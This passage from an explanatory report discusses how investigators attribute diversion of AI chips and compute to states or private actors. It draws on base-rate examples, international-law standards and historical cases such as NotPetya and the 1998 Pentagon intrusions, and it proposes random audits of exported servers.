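Positive results need similar care. Suppose, in another invented example, that one building in 10,000 is a hidden data centre, and that a computer program recognises 95% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings. Among a million buildings, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Fewer than one in 100 flagged buildings would be a hidden data centre, so investigators would need other evidence before demanding an inspection.

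### Who gave the order

Attribution means deciding who is responsible for an act. For diversion, investigators first have to identify the people who moved the chips or broke into the computers, then establish whether and how a government was involved.

| Government's role | Evidence for it | What people mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| directed the diversion | orders, payment for a set task, or officers who choose the targets | a government customer at the end of the chain |
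| tolerated it | officials who knew, could have stopped it and didn't | police without the staff or laws to act |
| merely gained from it | benefits, with no sign that officials knew in advance | a secret order that nobody has found |

International lawyers set a high standard for showing that a state directed a group's actions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but didn't hold it responsible for their abuses because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations involved. By that standard, a ministry that bought smuggled chips from a dealer would not be responsible for the smuggling unless it had directed the smuggling itself. Intelligence analysts usually accept less evidence, since they want to predict what an actor will do next and don't have to persuade a court.

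Good attribution generally combines several kinds of evidence. In 2013 Mandiant linked years of intrusions to a Chinese military unit. It traced internet connections to the district of Shanghai where the unit had its headquarters, and matched the victims to industries the Chinese government had named as priorities. Each clue could have had an innocent explanation, but together they were hard to explain unless the unit was responsible. American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers the following year, but they have never faced trial.

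Investigators can mistake private activity for a state's. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq because it had a plausible motive and the timing was suspicious, but they had no evidence that it had ordered the intrusion. The culprits were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. An analyst could make the same mistake about the Houston case, in which more than $50 million came from companies and individuals with ties to China. China has millions of private companies, so the origin of the money does not show that the government sent it.

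Analysts can also mistake a state's operation for ordinary crime. In June 2017 a program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world, locking computers and demanding a ransom. It looked like extortion, but paying didn't get the files back. In 2018 Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military. A state that diverted chips could disguise its role in the same way by hiring an ordinary broker, paying the market price and letting him believe his customer was a private company. If police arrested him, he would sincerely deny any link to a government.

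This second mistake is harder to correct. The culprits of 1998 confessed, and a court can examine a private smuggler's bank account. Evidence that a government gave an order is usually in its own files or in another country's secret intelligence, which officials may summarise without publishing. Outsiders then have to rely on the agency's past record, and most of them should grade the source F, meaning that they cannot judge its reliability.

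### Two blind spots

Investigators find private diverters more easily than state ones, so a count of known cases can mislead even when every case in it is real. In another invented example, private groups run 100 diversions of 1,000 H100e each, and states run 20 of 10,000 each. Investigators find 25 of the private diversions and one of the state diversions.

| | True number | True compute | Known number | Known compute |
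|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 100 | 100,000 H100e | 25 | 25,000 H100e |
| State | 20 | 200,000 H100e | 1 | 10,000 H100e |

In this example, states have two thirds of the diverted compute, but private groups have 71% of the diverted compute that investigators know about. This reversal depends entirely on the chosen numbers. If investigators found states as easily as private groups, the record would show the true shares. Nobody has measured how often investigators find either group diverting AI compute.

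People may also overestimate what states can do. Few outsiders can check an intelligence agency's abilities, and several groups benefit from a high estimate. The agency's rivals can use it to ask for money, security companies can use it to sell protection, and the agency itself may enjoy the reputation. In 1959 and 1960, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, they had reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four. People can underestimate states too. Before Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, many people outside government would have dismissed an accurate description of American internet surveillance as paranoid.

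Officials could reduce the first blind spot by checking chips at random, not only where they already have suspicions. The American tax authority uses random audits to help estimate undeclared income. If the Commerce Department checked 1,000 randomly chosen servers exported to Southeast Asia and couldn't find 30 of them, it could estimate that about 2% to 4% of all servers exported there were missing. Officials could then use this measurement instead of a guess based on tax evasion and fraud. They still couldn't measure how many chips a government had taken from companies on its own territory, because American inspectors can't make random checks there.
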